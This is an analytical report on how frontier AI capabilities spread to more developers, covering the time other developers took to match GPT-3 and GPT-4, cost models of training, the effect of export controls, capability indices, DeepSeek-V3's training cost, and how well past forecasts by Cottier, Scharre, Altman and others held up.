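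MosaicML then released its own 30-billion-parameter model in mid-2023. According to Databricks' *MPT-30B*, the model exceeded the quality of GPT-3, and its license allowed anyone to download it and use it commercially. In November 2022, Cottier had been 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was clearly better than GPT-3. These accounts suggest that such a model became available between two and a half and three years after GPT-3.

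The price of reproducing GPT-3 has kept falling. *Speedrunning GPT3* describes a 4-billion-parameter model that in 2026 came close to GPT-3's accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The main run took about 1,600 hours on NVIDIA B300 chips, at an estimated cost of $5,600 to $10,000, and the developers used only known techniques. The comparison covers a narrow set of tests and the estimate excludes the cost of experiments, so the result does not show that $10,000 is enough to match everything GPT-3 could do. Even so, thousands of organizations could now pay for such a run. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this growth in the number of actors the access effect.

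### Forecasts that have come due

Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers, which he took to be Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less about their language models. He was right, since all three disclosed the size and training data of their models in 2022, whereas the leading developers of 2026 mostly disclose neither. He also predicted, with 65% confidence, that Google would release fewer of its best models openly. He was right about this too, as Google's flagship Gemini models are closed.

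His forecast of the number of developers was less certain. About ten had trained GPT-3-like models by August 2022. With the Chinchilla savings, he expected about 100 more developers to do so within two years if money were the only barrier, but only 20 once he allowed for the shortage of skilled staff. Nobody has published an exact count. Epoch AI found more than 40 models from 2023 alone that were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, though some came from the same developers. The newcomers by August 2024 included Anthropic, Mistral, Inflection, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, 01.AI, MosaicML and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The forecast of 20 was probably closer than the forecast of 100, and may have been too low.

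Cottier underestimated how quickly spending might grow. In an online comment, he called it plausible that even the biggest developers would not be spending $100 million on compute for one final training run by 2030. Grok 4's training run, by July 2025, had probably cost several times that. In the same comment, he expected that only big technology companies, heavily funded laboratories and states would remain able to carry out the largest runs, which has largely happened.

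Cottier gave a 70% chance that, for the five years to late 2027, at least one developer would stay within a year of the best language models and deliberately spread its capabilities. The forecast has held up fairly well so far. DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro roughly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index within about a year of GPT-5's release. Cottier had suggested Meta as such a developer, but Meta's 2026 flagship is closed, and most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China.

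### What has changed since GPT-3

GPT-3 is a single case, and other models of the period spread at different speeds. Small companies matched OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 within months. Cottier attributed this largely to cost. Stable Diffusion, one of the rival image generators, was roughly 36 times cheaper to train than GPT-3 because it needed about a sixth of the compute and its developers had A100 GPUs. His evidence covers only public projects. Anthropic, whose founders included people who had built GPT-3, is not on his list, though it may well have had a comparable model in 2021.

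Some changes since then have made frontier models harder to reproduce. A newcomer can no longer copy the leaders' settings from their papers, although Chinese open-weight developers still publish many of theirs. A final run of 10^26 FLOP also costs about $190 million at October 2026 prices, 16 times Cottier's estimate for GPT-3.

Other changes make copying a model easier. In 2020, Google had the means to match GPT-3 but saw little reason to, whereas today every large laboratory watches its rivals' releases closely. Far more people have worked on a large training run, and they have spread to dozens of companies. Developers can also use distillation, which Cottier's study did not cover. Because some changes make copying harder and others make it easier, GPT-3's lags of 7 to 23 months are a poor guide to how long a copy would take today. GPT-4 is a better guide because other developers matched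 it under conditions closer to the present ones.

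## Cost models of who can reach a given capability

The price of matching GPT-3 fell because chips became cheaper and training methods improved. The same two trends have made other kinds of AI model cheaper to train. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz and colleagues give this example in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, where they model how falling costs affect developers with large and small budgets. Cost models like this one project costs, so estimating how many developers can reach a capability also requires an estimate of how many organizations have a budget of each size.

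### From dollars to performance

Pilz and colleagues treat training as two conversions. Dollars buy operations, and operations produce performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is spending on training compute. The function f_h is hardware price-performance, which turns dollars into operations, and f_a is algorithmic efficiency, which turns operations into performance, p. Performance is directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts text. A capability is something the model can do in the real world, such as solving coding problems. Capabilities can appear abruptly even when performance improves smoothly.

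Both functions improve over time, so the same spending buys better performance next year than today. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect.

The access effect follows from the performance effect. Suppose that a performance level p* costs i* dollars today. Next year, i* dollars will buy more than p*. If performance rises continuously with spending, some smaller sum will be enough for p*. On a graph of performance against spending, the curve moves up and to the left. The upward shift is the performance effect, and the leftward shift is the access effect.

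*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) introduced the idea, applying it to training data instead of money. In its model, a better method makes d examples as useful as a larger number, g(d), would have been before. More data always improves performance in the model, so the better method benefits every developer and reduces the data needed to reach each level of performance.

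A numerical version shows how far behind a smaller developer would be. Suppose that better chips and methods together make each dollar of training four times as productive every year. The cost of any fixed level of performance then falls fourfold a year. A developer with a constant budget 1/R the size of the leader's reaches each level later than the leader by

lag = ln R / ln 4 years

An organization with a sixteenth of the leader's budget lags by two years, and one with a thousandth lags by about five. Faster progress shortens the lag even when the budget ratio stays the same.

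### Three types of developer

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with three types of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that add AI tools to their products, spend significant sums but do not try to lead. Compute-limited actors include individuals, academics and small collaborative projects. In their illustration, a model gains "Capability X" when its performance passes a certain level.

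At time 0, nobody can train a model with Capability X. By time 1, efficiency has improved enough for the large investor to do it, while the secondary actor and the individual have improved but still fall short. The secondary actor reaches Capability X at time 2 and the individual at time 3. By then, the large investor's models far exceed the level required for Capability X.

If the cost of reaching a given capability falls fourfold each year, a capability that costs a large investor $100 million in year 1 would be affordable to a secondary actor with about $6 million in year 3 and to an individual with about $100,000 in year 6. By then all three can train a model with that capability, but only the large investor is at the frontier, because its unchanged $100 million budget buys performance that would have cost about $100 billion in year 1.

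### Growing budgets, secret methods and performance ceilings

This example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency improvements, that actors have only the models they train themselves, and that useful performance has no upper limit. Pilz and colleagues then consider what happens without each assumption.

AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and the largest spenders accounted for most of the growth. Suppose that two developers start with equal budgets, and only the leader raises its spending, by a factor of 2.4 a year, which is about how fast the cost of training leading models has grown. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, the other developer keeps reaching new capabilities but falls further behind, matching the leader's year-five model 3.2 years late and its year-ten model 6.3 years late.

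Leaders can also keep improvements to themselves. They employ more researchers, and some design their own chips. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Smaller developers then have to wait for leaks, rediscover the methods or hire people who know them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways they can compensate: improve algorithms and data faster than the leaders, copy the leaders' innovations, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Even a published method may help small training runs less than large ones, a possibility researchers have begun to test.

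Many actors can use a capability without being able to train a model that has it. They can pay to use a leading developer's model online, but the developer keeps control and can cut them off. They can also download an open-weight model, which its developer cannot take back, or steal the weights of a closed one.

A ceiling on useful performance helps smaller developers catch up. Classifiers have recognized handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a much larger budget now buys almost no improvement on that task. The leader gains little from further progress, while training costs continue to fall for everyone else.

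A leader can stay dominant even near a performance ceiling. A slight advantage may decide the outcome in trading or a lawsuit, and customers may stay with a model built into software they already use. Large companies can also earn more from the same improvement. Tucker and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in user engagement brings in more money for a company with more users.

### How fast training costs fall

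Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, put numbers on both conversions. He assumed that the price-performance of AI chips doubles every 2.1 years and that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, or 0.7 years. After t years, the cost of matching a given model is then

cost(t) = cost(0) × 2^(−t/2.1) × 2^(−t/0.7)

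In five years, an operation becomes 5.2 times cheaper and the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls 141-fold. Together these reduce the cost about 736-fold, which means it halves every 6.3 months. Scharre rounds the five-year reduction to 1,000-fold.

The five-year result depends heavily on the two rates. Scharre gives 95% confidence intervals for the doubling times of 5.3 to 13 months for algorithmic efficiency and 1.6 to 2.91 years for price-performance. The cost would fall about 80-fold in five years if both doubling times were at the slow end, and about 22,000-fold if both were at the fast end. Researchers have since measured algorithmic efficiency in other ways and found a range of rates.

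The table below applies Scharre's central rates to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, which he expected to cost $155 million. The last column gives his projection for the largest training run, whose cost doubles every 9.7 months. All amounts are in 2022 dollars.

| Year | Matching the 2024 model | Any run of 10^26 FLOP | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $155 million | $155 million | $280 million |
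| 2026 | $11 million | $80 million | $1.5 billion |
| 2028 | $0.8 million | $41 million | $9 billion |
| 2029 | $0.2 million | $30 million | $20 billion |

The cost of 10^26 FLOP falls slowly because only cheaper chips reduce it. Better methods reduce the compute needed to match the 2024 model to about 2 × 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A developer could therefore match that model for less than $1 million and still be unable to afford a run that meets the legal threshold.

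With better training methods, a run of 10^26 FLOP produces a stronger model each year. Scharre expected the largest runs to reach 10^28 FLOP in the late 2020s. About five years later, a developer could match their results with only 10^26 FLOP. He saw this as one argument for keeping the legal threshold at 10^26 FLOP as methods improve.

The figures in the last column cannot keep growing at this rate for long. Scharre thought that large companies could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training, and that only governments had spent more than that on a single technology project. In a slower projection, he lengthened the doubling time of training costs by 1.5 months each year, which puts the cost of the largest run at $1.2 billion in 2027 and $4.3 billion in 2030.

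Scharre's hardware assumption looks too optimistic when compared with rental prices. At October 2026 rents, 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million on H100s, more than twice the $80 million in the table, and inflation since 2022 explains only a small part of the difference. Newer chips can perform an operation more cheaply, but their rents have risen even faster. Scharre also projected that a developer would first reach 10^26 FLOP in early 2024, about a year before xAI introduced Grok 3. He projected that matching GPT-4 would cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026, figures that can now be compared with what developers spent.

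### Developers who cannot buy new chips

Scharre also estimated costs for developers affected by American export controls. He assumed that they could adopt better methods but could use no chips better than those of 2020, when NVIDIA released the A100. Training a frontier model n years after 2020 would cost them 2^(n/2.1) times as much as it would cost a developer with the latest chips.

In 2024 the penalty is almost fourfold, so a $280 million model costs a restricted developer about $1 billion. The penalty rises to fivefold in 2025 and tenfold in 2027. Some captions in Scharre's report put the cut-off at 2022, but his cost figures match a cut-off in 2020.

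Better algorithms eventually make up for the older chips. Algorithmic efficiency doubles three times as fast as price-performance in this model, so a restricted developer can match a frontier model for its original cost after n/3 years. For a 2027 model, the delay is about two years and four months, which is consistent with Scharre's estimate of two to three years. The delay grows by four months for each year the restrictions last.

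At least two of Scharre's later cost figures seem too low. He projects that a restricted developer's cost of matching a 2026 frontier model would fall from over $10 billion to about $50 million by 2030 through better methods alone. At the rate of improvement he uses, better methods would reduce the cost about 52-fold in four years, to roughly $200 million. The $50 million figure fits a developer that also benefits from better chips. His projection for a 2028 frontier model has the same problem. This does not change the estimate of a two-to-three-year delay, but it makes the fall in cost look about four times larger than it should.

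Real developers may face a smaller cost penalty than Scharre's formula gives, because Chinese companies can smuggle or rent foreign chips or buy improved Chinese ones. The formula gives a sevenfold penalty for 2026, while the penalty for renting H20s instead of H100s is just over threefold. These figures are not directly comparable, because the formula compares old chips with the newest ones, and the H100 was no longer new. The penalty could also be larger than the formula gives, because Scharre leaves out the engineering difficulty of connecting very large numbers of older chips and assumes that restricted developers can learn the latest methods, which becomes less likely as leading developers publish less.

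### From cost to the number of developers

A fall in training cost adds developers only if some organizations have budgets between the old cost and the new one. If no organization had a training budget between $10 million and $100 million, a drop from $100 million to $11 million would add no developers.

A simple way to fill this gap is to assume that budgets follow a power law, as many measures of company size roughly do. The number of organizations with a training budget above B is then

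N(B) = k × B^(−a)

Here k sets the overall number of organizations, and a describes how quickly that number falls as the budget rises. If the cost of a capability falls fourfold, from B to B/4, the number able to afford it becomes

N(B/4) = k × (B/4)^(−a) = 4^a × N(B)

If the cost falls fourfold each year, the number of organizations able to reach the capability doubles each year with a = 0.5 and quadruples with a = 1. Fourfold is a reasonable round number, since Scharre's rates imply a yearly fall in cost of about 3.7-fold.

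The next table is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts with ten organizations and shows how many could pay after four years if their budgets did not change. It uses Scharre's yearly rates for fixed compute and for the largest run.

| Goal | Change in cost per year | Number after four years, a = 0.5 | Number after four years, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a fixed capability | falls 4-fold | 160 | 2,560 |
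| Use a fixed amount of compute | falls 1.39-fold | 19 | 37 |
| Match the largest run | rises 2.36-fold | 2 | fewer than 1 |

Depending on the goal, the number of organizations able to reach it can therefore go from ten to thousands, a few dozen or almost none. The value of *a* also matters, but mainly for fixed capabilities, where it changes that number sixteenfold.

No one has measured a for training budgets. About fifteen organizations have the hardware or money for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and perhaps 40 to 100 have enough for a run of 10^25, which costs a tenth as much. Those rough estimates would put a between 0.43 and 0.82. The number able to pay for a fixed capability would then grow between 1.8-fold and 3.1-fold a year. If every budget also doubled each year, that annual growth factor would be multiplied by 2^a.

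Many organizations with enough money would still lack the skilled staff, which is why Cottier cut his forecast for GPT-3-like models by four-fifths. The power law is least reliable for very cheap models. Thousands of companies could spend $100,000 on training, but most have no reason to, especially if they can download an equally good model.

Falling costs make it more likely that a model with a given capability can be downloaded because, as Scharre argues, some developer willing to publish the weights can eventually afford to train one. He counted 35 months before an open equivalent of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and seven months for GPT-3.5. His figure of 14 months for GPT-3 is probably too short, since GPT-NeoX-20B came out 21 months after GPT-3 and was still clearly weaker. Once the weights are public, the number of organizations that can use the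 capability jumps, while the number that train their own model may even fall.

### Lasting oligopoly or a university laboratory

Scharre expected rising costs to leave only a few organizations at the frontier. If the largest training runs cost more than companies could pay, he thought the only remaining competitors might be the United States, China and the European Union.

Some researchers expect the leaders to keep their advantage even if training becomes easier to organize. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) examines methods for training a model on widely separated chips with little communication between them. These methods could let more actors train advanced models, but the largest cloud companies could also use them and would still have far more chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes from the performance effect that if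 a policy concerns only the most capable models of the day, monitoring the actors with the most compute may be enough.

Qureshi (2024) predicts in *Compounding Intelligence* that a graduate student will eventually be able to train human-level AI on an ordinary university cluster. A cluster of 64 H100s, for example, can perform about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days. At Scharre's rate of algorithmic progress, and with no new chips, that would be enough to match a 2024 model of 10^26 FLOP in about 2030 and Scharre's projected frontier model of 2026 in about 2035. Matching the 2026 model would require methods more than 10,000 times as efficient as those of 2026, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

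Qureshi also expects that only the largest technology companies will be able to afford the next generations of models. His two predictions are compatible, because the student reproduces an old capability while the companies develop new ones.

There is more disagreement about whether the leaders' advantage will continue to matter. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it will shrink even if their spending keeps growing exponentially. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its budget by 3.57 each year. For both, chips become 1.4 times as cost-effective each year and methods 2.8 times as efficient. Each model's loss follows the formula

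L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

C is compute, adjusted for better methods. Each further reduction in loss requires a larger increase in C, so the leader's extra spending lowers loss by less and less. With these values, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and falls to 0.09 after ten years, when the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much. With an older scaling law, in which returns diminish more slowly, the gap takes about ten years to peak.

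Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence for such a convergence. Models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use had moved closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But this compares what users can buy, and some cheap models come from the leading developers. When the researchers compared models by parameter count, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow. They were also unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which leading developers now rely on heavily and which can teach a model things that are not in human text.

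Three of the same researchers later found that whether the gap closes depends on how capability is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap always disappears in the long run on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score, if performance never falls as compute increases. But if a measure has no upper limit and keeps growing at least as fast as log log C, where C is compute, then under mild conditions a developer whose compute grows faster keeps a lasting lead.

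The same results can look different when measured by score than by error rate. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. At that rate, a developer with a thousand times as much compute as a rival trains a model that makes about a third as many errors. If the rival's model scores 90%, the leader's scores about 96.5%, a gap of 6.5 percentage points. If the rival's model scores 99.9%, the leader's scores about 99.97%, and the gap is only 0.07 points, although the ratio of errors is the same.

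Whether a user needs a model from one of the developers with the most compute depends on the use. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who work with AI. One checks the code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. As accuracy approaches 100%, that engineer could choose a model from any of a growing number of developers. The other wants the AI to complete the longest possible task without help. Task length has no obvious upper limit, so that engineer may always prefer a model from one of the few developers with the most compute.

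## Forecasts about GPT-4-class models compared with outcomes

At the end of 2023, only OpenAI offered a model as good as GPT-4. In *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, Willison (2024) recalls writing that December that nobody else yet knew how to build one. A year later, 18 organizations had a model that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard. Several people had publicly predicted how far other developers would catch up. Some meant catching up to GPT-4, while others meant catching up to whatever model was best by then.

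### Predictions from 2023 and early 2024

In April 2023, Anthropic was trying to raise $5 billion over two years. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) describes the company's investor presentation, which TechCrunch had obtained. Anthropic planned to spend a billion dollars to build a model called Claude-next within 18 months. It expected the model to be ten times as powerful as existing ones and to need 10^25 FLOP. It also expected the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 to be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

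Anthropic's prediction covered only the most advanced models of the years after 2026, so it could still be true even if a hundred developers matched GPT-4 before then. A company raising money also has a reason to tell investors that the leading developers will soon be too far ahead to catch.

In the same month, a senior Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) names as Luke Sernau, argued nearly the opposite in an internal memo. Sernau thought that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning a lasting protection against competitors, because volunteers were improving open models faster than either company could improve its own. The memo leaked in May, and SemiAnalysis published the full text in Patel and Ahmad (2023), *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, with a note that the firm disagreed with it.

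His main evidence was that within weeks of the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, people had adapted it to follow instructions for $100 to $300 per model. Many of them used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 table of parameters contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can express the correction to it as the product of two tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together contain only 65,536 numbers, or 256 times fewer.

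Sernau predicted that open models would "eventually eclipse" OpenAI's unless the company changed its approach, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. He also expected that small models that people could improve quickly would beat giant ones in the long run. But to support a prediction about the frontier, he cited comparisons of open models with ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which represented a fixed and fairly low level of capability. The standard version of ChatGPT was then much weaker than GPT-4. In one comparison, users preferred an open model called Koala, or had no preference, more than half the time.

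Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known prediction during a visit to India in June 2023. An investor asked him whether three very good Indian engineers with $10 million could build something substantial in AI. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman said startups with only $10 million were 'totally hopeless'* (2025) reports that he answered "it's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" and added that it was their job to try anyway.

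Many people in India took this as a claim about the whole country. The head of Tech Mahindra, a large Indian technology company, replied on Twitter that he accepted the challenge. According to Analytics Drift, Altman said that people had taken the remark out of context and that the question had been about competing with $10 million. On that reading, he predicted only that a very small team with a very small budget could not keep up with OpenAI, not that nobody would match GPT-4.

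Paul Scharre's forecast, from March 2024, covered both the frontier, where he expected few developers, and GPT-4's level, which he expected to spread quickly. Scharre took $50 million as the cost of training a GPT-4-level model in 2022. At his rate of algorithmic progress, a doubling of efficiency every 8.4 months, the cost two years later would be

$50 million / 2^(24/8.4) ≈ $7 million

even if chips had not improved at all. With cheaper chips as well, it would be about $4 million.

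### The first developers to match GPT-4

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and its first two rivals appeared almost a year later. By Willison's account, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to outrank it, in February 2024, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus followed in March. On Epoch AI's index, however, Claude 3 Opus was the model that ended GPT-4's lead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* dates that change to February.

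Other organizations caught up with GPT-4 much faster than with GPT-3. On 31 December 2024, about 21 months after the model's release, 70 models from OpenAI and 17 other organizations ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. The other 17 were Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Amazon, NVIDIA, Mistral, Cohere, Reka AI, AI21 Labs, Nexusflow, Princeton University, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, 01.AI and Tencent. After GPT-3, only about ten developers or partnerships reached a similar scale in a little over two years, although Cottier counted them by compute rather than users' votes.

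On Chatbot Arena, a user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much like those of chess players. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, the expected share of votes for it is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model rated 20 points above GPT-4 would win about 53% of the votes against it, so "above GPT-4" can mean that users preferred the model's answers only slightly more often.

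Users also vote on what they can judge, which includes whether an answer is clear and friendly but often not whether a long technical answer is correct. Princeton, for example, entered a version of Gemma 2 that it had tuned on human preferences. Gemma 2 is a small open-weight model from Google with 9 billion parameters. Google reported that it scored about 71% on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, while OpenAI reported about 86% for GPT-4. Tuning for preferences can make answers more pleasant, but it adds little knowledge. Willison himself calls the leaderboard a "vibes-based" evaluation, though he also considered it the most useful single source.

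Sixteen developers had trained a model from scratch that users preferred to the original GPT-4. This count excludes Princeton, which did not train Gemma 2, and Nexusflow, which built its models on those of Meta and Alibaba.

### A more recent count from benchmark scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses benchmark scores, which measure correct answers, rather than votes. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, as it does in its compute estimates, but uses the model's capability in place of its training compute. It fits all the models and benchmarks together, so it can compare two models that have few or no tests in common. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

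Combining many benchmarks helps because any single one stops being informative as scores approach 100%. Suppose a model with a capability of 126 scores 50% on a benchmark and a model with 150 scores 92%. A model with 160 would score 97%, only 5 points higher, so telling the strongest models apart requires harder benchmarks.

The original GPT-4 scores 125.8. In the summer 2026 version of Epoch AI's table, at least nine developers have a model that scores higher. The table below shows one of the strongest recent models from each. The last column converts each model's distance from the top score into time, using Epoch AI's estimate that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

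| Developer | Model | Index score | Points above GPT-4 | Months behind the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 35.5 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 35.2 | less than 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 29.3 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 28.8 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 27.4 | 7 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 26.9 | 7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 25.6 | 8 |
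| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 23.9 | 10 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 23.1 | 11 |

All nine score so far above GPT-4 that errors in the scores cannot change the count. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the research group METR. If that still holds, the lowest-scoring model in the table could complete tasks about 25 times as long as GPT-4 could.

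The index is more likely to leave developers out than to include them wrongly. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and Epoch AI prioritizes testing frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is less complete. A specialized model can also score low even if it is very good in its own field.

The gaps between developers' scores are less reliable than the count. Scores shift slightly whenever Epoch AI adds new results and refits the curves. Developers can also optimize their models for well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI has some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu may therefore be further behind than the table shows.

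MiniMax and Baidu have almost certainly passed GPT-4, because their models scored about as well as DeepSeek's and Zhipu's on the Artificial Analysis index. Adding these two companies and Moonshot to the 16 developers from the end of 2024 gives 19 that have trained a GPT-4-class model from scratch. This total mixes three measures and includes companies that have since stopped, such as 01.AI. It is probably still too low, because it leaves out Xiaomi, ByteDance, Microsoft and several national projects. The true number could plausibly be above 25.

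### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-documented case of a GPT-4-class model that took much less compute than GPT-4. DeepSeek's technical report gives it 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Its training compute was therefore

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That amount of training compute is a third of the EU's threshold, less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, and too little to qualify for Epoch AI's mid-2025 list.

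The hardware figures fit this result. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. To supply the compute DeepSeek described in that time, each chip would have performed about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly a third of its usually quoted top speed. Other developers have reported similar shares, so DeepSeek could have trained V3 without any undisclosed chips.

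DeepSeek counted 2.79 million chip-hours, including later stages of training. It assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which gives the widely quoted cost of $5.6 million. According to its technical report, this covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Tom's Hardware notes that DeepSeek's actual spending is contested, but much of the dispute is about these other costs. The project's compute alone would have cost about $22 million if the final run used a quarter of it.

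V3 allows a direct test of Scharre's $7 million figure, which was about right. V3 used 6.4 times less compute than GPT-4, so with no change in chip prices, the cost of a $50 million run would have fallen to about $7.8 million. At Scharre's rate, it would have fallen to about $5 million by late 2024, slightly more than two years after OpenAI trained GPT-4. But V3 was clearly stronger than the original GPT-4, so matching GPT-4 should have taken less compute than V3 used.

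The forecast was right for the most efficient developers, but Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with nearly twice GPT-4's compute in the same year. DeepSeek-V3 is famous because it was cheap to train, and testing an optimistic forecast against the cheapest successful model will tend to confirm it. The $50 million starting point is also only an estimate.

Yi-Lightning, from 01.AI, provides similar evidence. It reportedly cost about $3 million to train, slightly less than the $4 million Scharre expected with both better algorithms and cheaper chips. But DeepSeek and 01.AI both wanted to be known for efficiency, and neither company's figure includes the cost of experiments.

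Scharre's figure for 2026, $250,000, is harder to test because hardly anyone now trains a model only to match GPT-4. The rate of algorithmic progress he assumed would reduce the compute needed to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Renting H100s to do that much computation would cost about $760,000 at October 2026 prices, three times his figure, mainly because chips have not become as cheap as he assumed.

### Why more developers reach GPT-4's level than its compute

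At the end of 2024, eleven developers had a known model above 10^25 FLOP, while 18 organizations outranked GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena. Only eight were in both groups. ByteDance, Inflection and Aramco had the compute but were not among the 18, possibly because nobody had entered their largest models. Ten organizations were in the opposite position. Estimates exist for four of them:

| Developer | Model | Compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-4's compute |
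|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro | 6.0 × 10^24 | 29% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 16% |
| 01.AI | Yi-Lightning | about 2 × 10^24 | 10% |

Open-weight models explain only a small part of the difference. Of the ten organizations, Princeton and Nexusflow adapted someone else's model, while the other eight trained their own. One or two of those eight may have passed 10^25 FLOP without outsiders knowing, but the table shows that they cannot all have done so.

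More training data per parameter probably explains less of the fall in the cost of training a model to a given level than people often assume. The Chinchilla result, which could have cut GPT-3's training compute by two-thirds, came out before OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, so GPT-4 probably benefited from it. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, but once model size and data are in balance, training a smaller model on more data mainly makes it cheaper to run, not cheaper to train to the same level.

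People can now run GPT-4-class models at home. In December 2024, Simon Willison ran Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on a two-year-old laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory, which had barely managed to run a GPT-3-class model in March 2023. He had not thought a model of that quality could run on so little hardware. But training a model of its size still took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which required the resources of a large company.

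Distillation is the hardest cause to measure, because the newcomer's total doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger model. It was already common in 2023. According to Patel and Ahmad's text of the memo, Vicuna's developers trained it, another adaptation of LLaMA, on conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. Google distilled the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 from a larger Google model before Princeton adapted it. DeepSeek used answers from its own reasoning model, R1, in V3's post-training. By February 2025, Altman was calling the industry's progress with distillation "incredible", according to Storyboard18.

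Developers can reduce training compute by similar amounts without copying a competitor. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute, yet it scores almost 15 points higher than GPT-4 on the capabilities index. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking each used about a fifth of GPT-4's compute and score about 20 points higher than it. Much of the improvement comes from reasoning.

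The main cause is therefore better methods in a broad sense, including mixture-of-experts designs, cleaner data and better post-training. Distillation also contributed, perhaps substantially for some developers. Nobody outside these companies can separate the two effects. The distinction matters for forecasts because leading developers could restrict access to their models to slow newcomers who depend on those models' outputs, but could not easily slow newcomers who rely on methods that are already public.

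### Which predictions held up

Altman's prediction still stands, although it is the forecast most often cited as a failure. When DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, people shared the video of his answer as an example of arrogance, and Tom's Hardware said it seemed way off the mark. But he was asked about a team of three engineers with $10 million, and no team that small and poorly funded has kept up with OpenAI. DeepSeek was larger and had more money. The Federal's *In U-turn, OpenAI's Sam Altman wants India to lead AI revolution* explains that it is owned and funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, and that its full costs for V3 were very probably above $10 million.

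The common reading of Altman's remark, that a newcomer with little money could not train a model like GPT-4, proved wrong. By late 2024, $10 million was enough for the final training run, though not for the experiments before it as well. Storyboard18 quotes Altman as saying, on a return visit to India in February 2025, that staying at the frontier of pre-trained models was still expensive, but that training small models and reasoning models had become "doable". At the time, India's government expected an Indian foundation model in about ten months. Sarvam, which had the help of government chips, presented its larger model after twelve.

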